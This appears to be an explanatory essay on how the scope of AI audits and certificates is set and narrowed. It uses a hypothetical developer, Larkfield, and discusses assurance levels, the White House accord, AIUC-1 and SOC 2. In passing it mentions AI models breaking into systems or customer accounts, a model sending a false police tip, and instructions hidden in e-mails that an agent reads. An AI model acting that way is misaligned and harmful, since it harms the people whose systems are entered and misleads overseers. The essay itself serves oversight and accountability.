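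An AI version would need a register of models and an audit report that identifies each model it covers. If the register listed 14 Larkfield models and the report covered 11, software would flag the other three for every buyer. In the earlier example, this has the same effect as every buyer reading the scope. If buyers' software also rejected incomplete reports, Larkfield would earn nothing from the narrow audit, which would cost it 3.

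The difficulty is compiling the register. Browsers encounter certificates as people visit websites, so an authority cannot easily use one in secret, but nobody outside Larkfield encounters a model that only Larkfield's engineers use. If Larkfield supplies the register, it could leave the same model out of both the register and the audit, and the software would not detect the omission.

Brundage and colleagues suggest accounting for the developer's computing power as a partial solution. If Larkfield's records explain only 80% of the work its chips did, the rest might have gone into a model it has not disclosed. They consider this accounting technically difficult and expect auditors at lower levels of assurance to rely on the company's own statements. For public models, auditors can use statistical signatures to check that the model they tested is the one customers get. An early project called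 stampr-AI already looks for changes in the "fingerprints" of models available through APIs.

### Auditing the whole organisation

Accounting for computing power is part of a broader proposal by Brundage and colleagues that auditors treat the company as the most important thing they assess. An audit may still focus on one model, but the auditor should explain how the findings relate to the rest of the company. The auditor would examine the company's models and systems together with its computing hardware and its governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and how.

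This helps because the worst problem may lie outside the product. A company can have a well-protected API and still store its model weights carelessly, which an audit of the API would not detect. Thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues, who think many more thefts remain unknown to the public.

Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how far an audit has gone. They estimated the dates in the table in January 2026, assuming for the top two levels that significant investment would begin soon.

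| Level | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system and some related documents | Undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2 | One or more systems and wider company practices, over months | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Any system, process or decision, over several years | Very sophisticated deception | Perhaps early 2027 |
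| AAL-4 | Everything, with short-notice inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues think that every leading AI system should have at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the most advanced companies should soon aim for AAL-2. They estimate that the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. But their presumption that everything is in scope starts only at AAL-3, which they did not consider feasible when they wrote. An AAL-1 audit reveals fairly little about the company as a whole, and the level itself does not stop the developer from choosing its best-behaved system.

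A cheaper arrangement would put everything in scope by default and let the auditor choose what to examine closely. Suppose Larkfield has 20 systems, three of them have serious faults, and the auditor can afford to examine four. If Larkfield picks the four, it can avoid all three faulty systems. If the auditor picks at random, the chance of including at least one faulty system is 1 − (17 × 16 × 15 × 14) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17), or about 51%. The audit costs about the same either way. An auditor who knows which systems are riskiest should do better, and Larkfield has a reason to fix all 20 because it cannot predict which ones the auditor will choose.

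### Letting the auditor widen the scope

An auditor may discover midway through that the original scope missed something important. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as they work and to choose their own tests, so that they do more than confirm the developer's. They also recommend that auditors publish or record their planned tests in advance, to prevent anyone from changing the pass mark after seeing the results. These two recommendations can conflict, but an auditor could keep the original plan as a minimum and record each addition and the reason for it.

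A developer may object that an auditor who can look beyond the developer's chosen scope will see its trade secrets. The concern is reasonable because one auditor may work for several competitors. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use monitored devices and work on the company's premises, and that small teams see the most sensitive material but take no part in decisions where that access could create a conflict of interest. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may do. A mediator could settle disputes about scope quickly enough to avoid stalling the audit.

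Secrecy about the scope itself is harder to justify. Brundage and colleagues want a public summary of scope but also think that disclosing its details would often be inappropriate. A developer could resolve much of this tension by publishing counts, such as "The auditor could examine 18 of our 20 systems." This would reveal nothing about an unreleased product, but customers would know to ask about the other two systems.

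Payment is a more serious problem, because an auditor hired by Larkfield may hesitate to pursue an awkward line of inquiry for fear of losing next year's contract. Fees that do not depend on the result help, but the auditor can still hope for future work. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, customers in high-stakes sectors, a regulator's fund and an industry levy as alternative sources of payment. They do not choose between these because there is little evidence about how well they work, but their AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay.

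Insurers are a promising choice to set the scope because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. But an insurer cares most about the losses it has agreed to cover, so if its policy excludes harm to users' mental health, it has little reason to pay for an audit that includes that harm. A public fund could cover such harms, although officials would need a fair way to divide the money. Auditors who bill by the hour also gain from widening the scope, so whoever pays them will need a way to challenge unnecessary work.

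### Regulating the company instead of the model

Lawmakers can take some choices about scope away from both the developer and its auditor by applying a law to companies, perhaps based on their revenue or AI spending, rather than to models above a computing threshold. All of a company's models can then fall under the same duties, including small models and those it never releases. A developer can dispute whether a given model meets a computing threshold, and applying the law to the company removes many of the arguments about whether a model is "frontier" or a modest update.

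California's law is partly company-based. Because its revenue test counts affiliates, a developer cannot avoid the heavier duties by moving its research into a small subsidiary. But the law defines frontier models by compute. A fully company-based law would cover everything a qualifying company builds unless the company can justify an exclusion.

But a small company can build a dangerous model, especially by training it on a larger model's output. A revenue threshold would miss that company and might make a large company with harmless products pay for scrutiny it doesn't need. Brundage and colleagues note that every threshold produces both kinds of error, and that indirect measures such as revenue and compute are popular with lawmakers because they are easy to administer. They mention letting knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions. Lawmakers could also let regulators add a small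 company whose model scores highly on tests of dangerous capabilities.

Company-based regulation also specifies only who has duties. A law could cover every model Larkfield owns and still require only "an independent audit", leaving Larkfield to choose what the auditor sees. Company-based regulation therefore works best with a default-in rule.

### An authority that fixes what counts as a test

The developer has the least discretion when a public authority specifies the test. Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage version of this in *Bounding the Black Box*. First, an authority publishes an acceptable failure rate, δ, and a domain of inputs, ε, where the system must meet it. Then an assessor samples inputs from the domain and calculates an upper limit on the system's true failure rate. The system passes only if this limit is no higher than δ. Inputs outside the domain are uncertified, and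 the product should detect them while running.

Their worked example is a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The authority divides the domain into conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, and estimates how often a car meets each one. It then adds up the risks:

total failure rate ≈ sum over conditions of (frequency of the condition × failure rate in that condition).

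Suppose glare affects 10% of driving and the system fails in 1 in 1,000 cases of glare. Glare adds 0.0001 to the total failure rate. Under this scheme, the authority decides whether glare counts, so the carmaker can't make the total look better by leaving it out.

Under Levy and Perl's proposal, choosing δ is a value judgement that someone outside the developer must make, much as a government sets a speed limit by deciding how many accidents it will tolerate. But they expect regulators to consult developers about the domain. This is reasonable because developers know how their systems work, though it gives them some influence over the domain.

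The method's fallback also allows scope narrowing. The method assumes that certain scores from the system follow a bell curve. When they do not, the assessor may shrink the domain until they do, and certify only that part. Levy and Perl call this "domain narrowing" and require the assessor to flag the uncertified regions, which is more honest than omitting them silently. Narrowing could happen often with language models. Levy and Perl report that these models' scores frequently failed the bell-curve test when researchers introduced random typing errors.

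Demonstrating a very low failure rate also takes a very large number of samples. Levy and Perl use δ = 10⁻⁹ for the car and rely on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to fall from the true average. An assessor using this inequality needs about 23,000 samples to be 99% confident that the true failure rate is at most one percentage point above the estimate. Reducing that margin to one in a billion requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples. Levy and Perl present the car as a proof of concept and have not certified a real one.

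Their certificate does not cover deliberate attacks, because the method treats failures as random accidents. It would therefore be little help in judging whether Larkfield's model assists fraudsters, who choose their words to get around its refusals. The approach is more promising for a narrow product with honest users, such as an assistant that tells people which benefits form to fill in. For a general-purpose model, the authority would have to describe an enormous range of inputs, and if the domain it described omitted the important ones, Larkfield would receive a misleading certificate with a government's approval.

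A public authority may also be too slow or short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this criticism of a proposed US framework under which CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate leading models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. But the institute also thinks that, with roughly five leading developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from nothing. Slowness is a good reason not to make an authority approve every test, but a weaker objection to having it publish a default-in rule once and let auditors apply it.

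### The White House accord

None of these rules governs the largest planned expansion of AI auditing in the United States. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document, one page of which is signatures. It calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

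- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

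The accord had no dates at first, but the White House published deadlines in December. Stan lists them under SpaceX's name instead of xAI's. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

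The accord addresses scope a little. Mascellino reports that the controls should operate during both training and deployment, and that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. A company that ignored all its unreleased models would therefore have trouble claiming to follow the accord. This improves on certificates that name only commercial products, which matters especially after the summer's incidents.

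The auditor, however, must assess whether "those controls" work, and the company designs the controls. If a company has no control on an internal coding agent, an auditor who reads the wording narrowly has nothing to test there. Mascellino's account includes no rule on which models count as frontier, who chooses the systems the auditor examines, or whether anyone must publish the exclusions. The named risks do not include fraud or emotional dependence. Under this wording, a company could choose a broad or narrow scope and, in either case, truthfully say that it had hired an auditor.

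Nobody could easily overrule a company's choice of scope under the accord, which creates no new regulatory requirements, although it allows that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and sums up its terms as telling companies to police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

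The order of the deadlines may make this problem worse. Companies have to hire auditors a month before they need even minimum standards for the controls those auditors will assess. If the contract fixes the scope first, the company could later define its controls to fit that scope, though an auditor might use the month to argue for a broad one. The auditor might also help write the standards and then have to judge its own work.

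Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, warns about that conflict of interest in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). Desai argues that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai also gives the example of an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for a broader endorsement.

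Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it would benefit if the government required accredited auditors. Its clients also generally build their ISO 42001 scopes around the services they sell. Desai may still be right about the accord, and the history of security audits strongly supports the point about narrow scopes. But Desai's remedies mostly concern the auditor's qualifications, conflicts and methods. On scope, Desai asks for clear disclosure, which is the lightest remedy and, in the payoff example, usually fails unless most buyers read the disclosure. Desai also wants standards that smaller developers can afford. Varying the depth of the audit would achieve this more easily than letting each developer choose its scope.

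Of the stricter rules, a default-in rule would be the easiest to add to the accord before the first audits begin. Under it, each company would give its auditor a list of every model it is training or using, the auditor would choose which to examine, and the company would have to justify any exclusion. The rule would need no new law and no agency to run it. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, so they could adopt the rule together. That way, no company would look worse than its rivals for being the first to accept a broad audit.

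The companies may not want to, because they would be writing the rule for their own audits and each might prefer to stay free to choose the scope. The board committee could help, because if managers refused an auditor access, the auditor could complain to directors, although the directors work for the company too. Large customers have more leverage. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. If the US government refused to buy from a company whose auditor could not choose what to examine, a narrow audit would be worth much less to the company, even if no other customer read the scope.

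## Writing, checking and updating a scope statement

Even under a default-in rule, somebody has to write down what the assessment finally covered, and most readers see only that description.

Suppose Larkfield's models handle a billion conversations a month. The chat app accounts for 60% of them, the API for 30%, and Larkfield's own staff and automated agents for the other 10%. Larkfield has added its fraud filter to one API plan, called Business, and obtained a certificate for that plan. The Business plan handles a fifth of the API's conversations, so the certificate covers 0.2 × 30% = 6% of all conversations, or 60 million a month.

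### Why 6% of usage is not 6% of the risk

Larkfield should publish this figure, since few people who see "certified" on its website would guess that it is so low. The share changes if use is measured in computing instead of conversations. Larkfield's internal agents work for hours at a time. If each of their conversations used eight times as much computing as a customer's, internal use would account for 80 of every 170 units of computing, or 47%, and the Business plan's share would fall to 3.5%.

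Neither figure measures risk, which also depends on how often something goes wrong and how bad it is. Suppose one customer conversation in 10 million leads to a $10,000 loss. The expected loss is then $600,000 a month from the app, $300,000 from the API as a whole and $60,000 from the Business plan. Suppose also that one internal conversation in 10 billion leads to a $100 million disaster, such as an unreleased model breaking into a hospital's computers. That adds $1 million a month to the expected loss. The 10% of usage inside the company would then account for more than half of the expected loss, and the certificate would cover about 3% of the total.

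These loss figures are invented, and Larkfield could not estimate the last one from experience, because at that rate the disaster would happen about once in eight years. But internal use plausibly carries the most serious harms, since a company's own staff get the newest models first and often give them broader permissions. Outsiders also examine internal use the least. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that external assurance largely did not cover the risks of using leading models internally before release.

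The overall share may not matter to an individual customer. A firm that uses only the Business plan, in the way the assessor tested, could find the certificate adequate.

### The same scope, described twice

Larkfield's marketing department might describe the certificate like this:

> Larkfield's AI is independently certified as safe for business.

This sentence names no model, date or risk, and a reader could reasonably apply it to everything Larkfield sells. A better statement would start with the limits:

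> The assessor tested whether Lark 4.2, on the Business API plan, helps users commit fraud or reveals one customer's data to another. The certificate does not cover the chat app, other API plans, tools that customers connect, or Larkfield's internal use.

The details would follow.

| Item | What the statement covers |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Lark 4.2, with version 12 of its standing instructions and version 3 of the fraud filter |
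| Access route | Business API plan, text only, no tools connected |
| Parts of the organisation | API and safety teams (85 of 1,000 staff) and the contractor that reviews flagged conversations |
| Uses | Answering customers' questions and drafting text for staff, in English |
| Risks | Help with fraud; leaks of data between customers |
| Dates | Tests from 2 to 27 November 2026; expires on 30 November 2027, or earlier if a listed change occurs |
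| Share of usage | 6% of conversations and 3.5% of computing in October 2026 |

The statement would then list each exclusion.

| Exclusion | Reason | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app (60% of conversations) | Changed since its March assessment; new tests due in February | Board's audit committee |
| Other API plans (24%) | No fraud filter, so they would probably fail | Head of product; the assessor objected |
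| Internal use (10%) | Larkfield refused access | Chief executive; the assessor objected |
| Tools that customers connect | Larkfield cannot see or control them | Board's audit committee |
| Hiring and credit decisions | The plan's terms forbid them | General counsel |
| Help with making weapons | The assessor has no specialists | Board's audit committee |

Few companies would volunteer "would probably fail" as a reason for an exclusion, so the assessor should write the reasons, or at least confirm them. The names of the approvers are also informative. At Larkfield, for example, the head of product excluded their own plans from the scope. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* asks auditors to confirm that the people managing AI systems do not influence or control the assessment of those systems.

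The statement excludes internal use but covers leaks of customers' data, and a leak could begin with Larkfield's internal agents if they can read Business customers' conversations. The assessor should therefore require Larkfield to show that these agents have no such access, much as a shop must isolate a system to keep it out of a payment card assessment. If Larkfield can't show this, the statement should not claim to cover leaks.

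Because the scope statement excludes connected tools, the bank knows that the assessor did not test the ones its agent uses to read account data and send messages. The bank will need its own assessment. *Response to Consultation* (2026) usefully lists what such an assessment may cover. It was written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, and addressed to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Besides the model and its instructions, the list includes the agent's memory, tools, credentials, subordinate agents, points where a human must approve an action, and limits on money and time. AIUC adds that testing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a bank has properly controlled its agent, and discloses that it profits when firms buy assurance.

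*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to publish such details. An audit card would report six types of context alongside an evaluation's results, because even a technically rigorous evaluation is of little use if it is reported selectively or unclearly.

### Checking the statement against Larkfield's records

The assessor should start with an inventory of every model whose weights Larkfield holds, including who can reach each one and how. The assessor should then compare the inventory with computing records. Larkfield reports that internal use makes up 10% of conversations, but it accounts for 47% of the work in the computing records. Long-running agents may explain the difference, but so might a model missing from the inventory. The assessor can ask which jobs used the most computing and trace each one to a named model.

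The next step is to compare the scope statement with what Larkfield tells buyers. If a sales presentation shows the Business plan issuing refunds, it contradicts a scope that includes no tools. Either the assessor should test refunds or Larkfield should withdraw the slide. Larkfield might also point to its older security reports to fill a gap. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to check whether the scope of such reports included AI-specific risks.

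Incident records can reveal an omission that usage figures don't show. Suppose two of the 40 incidents Larkfield recorded last year involved the Business plan. That is 5%, close to the plan's share of conversations. But if three of the four most serious incidents happened during internal use, the scope leaves out the setting where Larkfield has had its worst problems. A short list of incidents is weaker evidence than a long one, because the company may have missed some. Anthropic, for example, took two months to detect and report the false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police.

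### What a sample of 3,000 conversations can rule out

The assessor can also check whether customers respect the excluded uses. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 conversations chosen at random from all billion and find none about hiring. If a share *p* of all conversations concerns hiring, the chance of such a result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

The probability that the sample contains no hiring conversations is 5% when their true share, p, is about 0.1%. The probability would be lower if the share were higher, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound. The true share may well be zero, but the sample is also consistent with a million hiring conversations every month, which is 0.1% of a billion.

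When a sample contains no cases, dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same bound.

| Conversations read, with no cases found | 95% upper bound | Possible cases in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

The assessor also has to sample the right conversations. Only about 180 of the original 3,000 would be from the Business plan, and finding no cases among 180 gives an upper bound of 1.7%. If the assessor draws all 3,000 from the Business plan and finds no cases, the bound for that plan is 0.1%, or 60,000 conversations a month. Some customers' contracts may forbid Larkfield to keep their conversations. The assessor cannot sample those, so the statement should give their share.

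Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only 80% of hiring conversations, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Software could read 3 million conversations, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would have to check 30,000 false alarms.

Sampling works for common uses such as hiring, where a few stray cases do limited harm. Help with weapons could be disastrous even if it occurred in only a thousand cases out of a billion, so that risk requires capability tests instead.

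### Warning signs

A reader without access to Larkfield's records can still look for signs of a misleading scope:

- **The name is broader than the boundary.** "FIPS" appeared in the names of encrypted USB drives whose certificates did not cover the password check on the owner's computer.
- **Nobody can point to the actual systems.** Georgia Tech reported a score for its whole "enterprise" that came from a model plan for a hypothetical lab.
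- **The assessor assumed friendly conditions.** The certificate for Windows 2000 assumed a network under one management, which ruled out ordinary use of the internet.
- **The announcement claims more than the certificate.** ServiceNow wrote that certification validated its "AI capabilities", and limited this to its management system in a footnote.
- **A label that the developer defines decides what is covered.** OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model "frontier".
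- **A safeguard depends on something the developer cannot measure well.** OpenAI argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, for which it had no robust test.
- **The scope includes only released products.** A research model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in at Hugging Face.
- **Outsiders cannot read the evaluation.** APACS would not release its report on the British card terminals or name the laboratory.

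Another sign, according to Desai, is that a developer pushes for a narrower scope in response to a serious vulnerability the evaluator has found. This may appear only in correspondence between the two, so the scope statement should record every change made after testing began, with its date and reason.

### When the full scope is confidential

If Larkfield publishes just the marketing sentence, a reader can conclude only that some assessor found some part of Larkfield acceptable by some standard. Anyone relying on the certificate should assume it excludes every product, use and risk that Larkfield does not name.

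Larkfield's silence is not strong evidence that it is hiding something, because the full scope statement might reveal an unreleased model or help an attacker find weak points. But these are poor reasons for refusing to say whether the certificate covers a plan already on sale. If Larkfield won't answer even that question, a buyer should become more suspicious, because a developer with a broad scope would normally want to advertise it.

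Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies publish a summarised or redacted report and give the full version to executives, the board and, in some cases, regulators. A large customer can ask for more than the published version. The bank could request a letter from the assessor, not from Larkfield's sales staff, stating whether the assessment covered the bank's plan and the current version, whether it covered fraud and data leaks, whether the assessor tested with tools connected, and whether Larkfield excluded anything over the assessor's objection. The assessor could answer each of these questions without revealing a trade secret.

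A parent has no such leverage. If the public summary does not name the app, the parent should not treat the certificate as evidence about the app.

### What should reopen the scope

An accurate statement can become out of date the next day. AIUC uses the term "material change" for one that could reasonably alter the risk, the effectiveness of a safeguard or an earlier conclusion. Its long list of examples includes changes to monitoring, suppliers and the number of users. For Larkfield, four kinds of change matter most:

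1. **A new model or version.** If Lark 4.3 replaces Lark 4.2, the assessor should repeat the fraud and leak tests. The same goes for a change to the filter or the model's standing instructions.
2. **A new tool or access route.** If Business customers can let the model send e-mails, the assessor has to test for new dangers, such as instructions hidden in the messages it reads.
3. **A new kind of use.** Suppose 30 of 3,000 sampled conversations turn out to be about debt advice. That is 1% of the sample, or perhaps 600,000 conversations a month on the Business plan, and nobody considered debt advice when writing the statement.
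4. **An incident or near miss.** If an internal agent gets into a customer's account, the exclusion of internal use needs another look, even if nobody was harmed.

AIUC generally prefers to reassess only what a change affects, if the company can show that the rest is unaffected. This makes frequent updates affordable. But a change that takes a system beyond what its owner approved should lead to a new decision before anyone expands its use.

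Deciding whether a change is material is difficult. Larkfield might call a new version a minor update, much as a developer might call a model "not frontier". Larkfield should therefore report every change of the listed kinds and let the assessor decide which are material. AACI's *Changes that affect the certificate* describes a similar arrangement in healthcare, where organisations must notify the certifier of changes that may affect their scope and the certifier reviews the impact.

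### Fixed terms and findings that lapse

ISO 42001 certificates last three years, with surveillance audits in the first and second years, according to *Maintaining Compliance*, a training page on startiso.pages.dev. Gomez and colleagues cite a gap of roughly 110 days between major releases of leading models. At that pace, a developer would release about ten models before one certificate expired.

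A three-year term makes some sense for an ISO 42001 certificate, because the certificate covers a management system. Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about governance, such as who can stop a release, goes out of date slowly. Assurance about logging and access controls goes out of date faster, and assurance about a model's behaviour fastest, because people invent new ways to get around its refusals. A long term is therefore reasonable for a finding that Larkfield has a working safety committee, but not for a finding that Lark 4.2 refuses to help fraudsters.

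Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails. Larkfield's finding on fraud might assume that the model is Lark 4.2, the filter is on and no tools are connected. If Larkfield turned off the filter, the finding would lapse that day instead of in November 2027.

This ties the finding to the system the assessor tested, but it can be disruptive. If Larkfield releases three models a year and each retest takes four weeks, customers will have no valid finding for 12 weeks a year, unless Larkfield holds back each release until the assessor has finished. Larkfield would also have an incentive to write loose assumptions that rarely fail, such as "a recent version of Lark". Someone also has to notice when an assumption fails. Brundage and colleagues propose automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as the API's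 behaviour and settings, and deeper periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture.

Testing on a fixed schedule avoids relying on the developer to report changes. If the assessor retests every three months, a fault that Larkfield introduces the day after a test could go unnoticed for almost three months. If faults arrive at random times, the average delay is about six weeks. Larkfield would do best to combine an expiry date, a short list of changes that end a finding early, and quarterly tests to catch unreported changes.

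### AIUC-1 and the choice of agent

AIUC-1, a certification AIUC launched in 2025 for AI agents, already includes regular retesting. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it combines quarterly red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave) with a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls. External auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate.

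The July 2026 version requires outside experts to test at least every three months for harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's intended role, invented facts and unauthorised use of tools. They must also test for any other high-risk outputs listed in the agent's risk taxonomy, which the certified company must draw up. A company may therefore avoid a test for a danger by leaving it out of the taxonomy, but it cannot remove the standard tests that way. This arrangement resembles the combination of a short compulsory list and the developer's own additions.

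AIUC's certificate applies to an identified "agentic system". Assessors scope the system by its capabilities, architecture and deployment context, and use the same method to determine which requirements apply. Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited, says a company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, such as those with the most autonomy or access to the most sensitive data. This is better than starting with whichever product customers ask about, but Schellman's wording does not make it a requirement.

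In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser objects that the scheme leaves "AI agent" undefined, which lets vendors choose both what to call an agent and which of their agents to submit. Vendors also have discretion over tools, data flows and the circumstances of use. Zeltser warns that a certificate covering just "the agent", without such details, usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

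AIUC has since proposed that the Financial Stability Board's glossary define an agent as software that pursues a goal set by someone else and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. A definition like this would help settle whether a product is an agent, but a vendor with ten agents could still submit its safest one.

AIUC-1 also leaves companies some discretion over when to reopen an assessment. Each company must document which changes to its system need formal review or approval, and must run its own tests on those changes before deploying them. If the bank decided that adding a payment tool was routine, it might not test the tool before customers used it. The next quarterly test should catch the problem if the testers know about the tool.

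Zeltser's most serious concern is about incentives, because AIUC writes the requirements, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies that issuers paid before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. This gives them a reason to test carefully, but only for harms their policies cover. According to Schellman, AIUC's staff also help applicants find gaps before the assessment, which comes close to the conflict of interest Desai warned about in connection with the White House accord.

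In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, announced that they would pair SOC 2 with AIUC-1. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that they call the result the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The schemes do complement each other, since at the bank a SOC 2 report could cover the controls around the service while AIUC-1 covered how the agent behaved. But "comprehensive" is too strong when the audited company influences the scope of both. If the SOC 2 report covered the bank's main platform and the AIUC-1 certificate covered an agent running somewhere else, both could be accurate and a customer would still lack assurance about the environment where the agent runs. A buyer should check that both documents name the same agent, version, tools and hosting environment.

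The AICPA could make that check easier. It is consulting on new criteria for how companies describe their systems in SOC 2 reports, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). If those criteria required a company selling an AI service to name its models, versions, tools and exclusions, buyers would get much of Larkfield's full statement in a document they already ask for.
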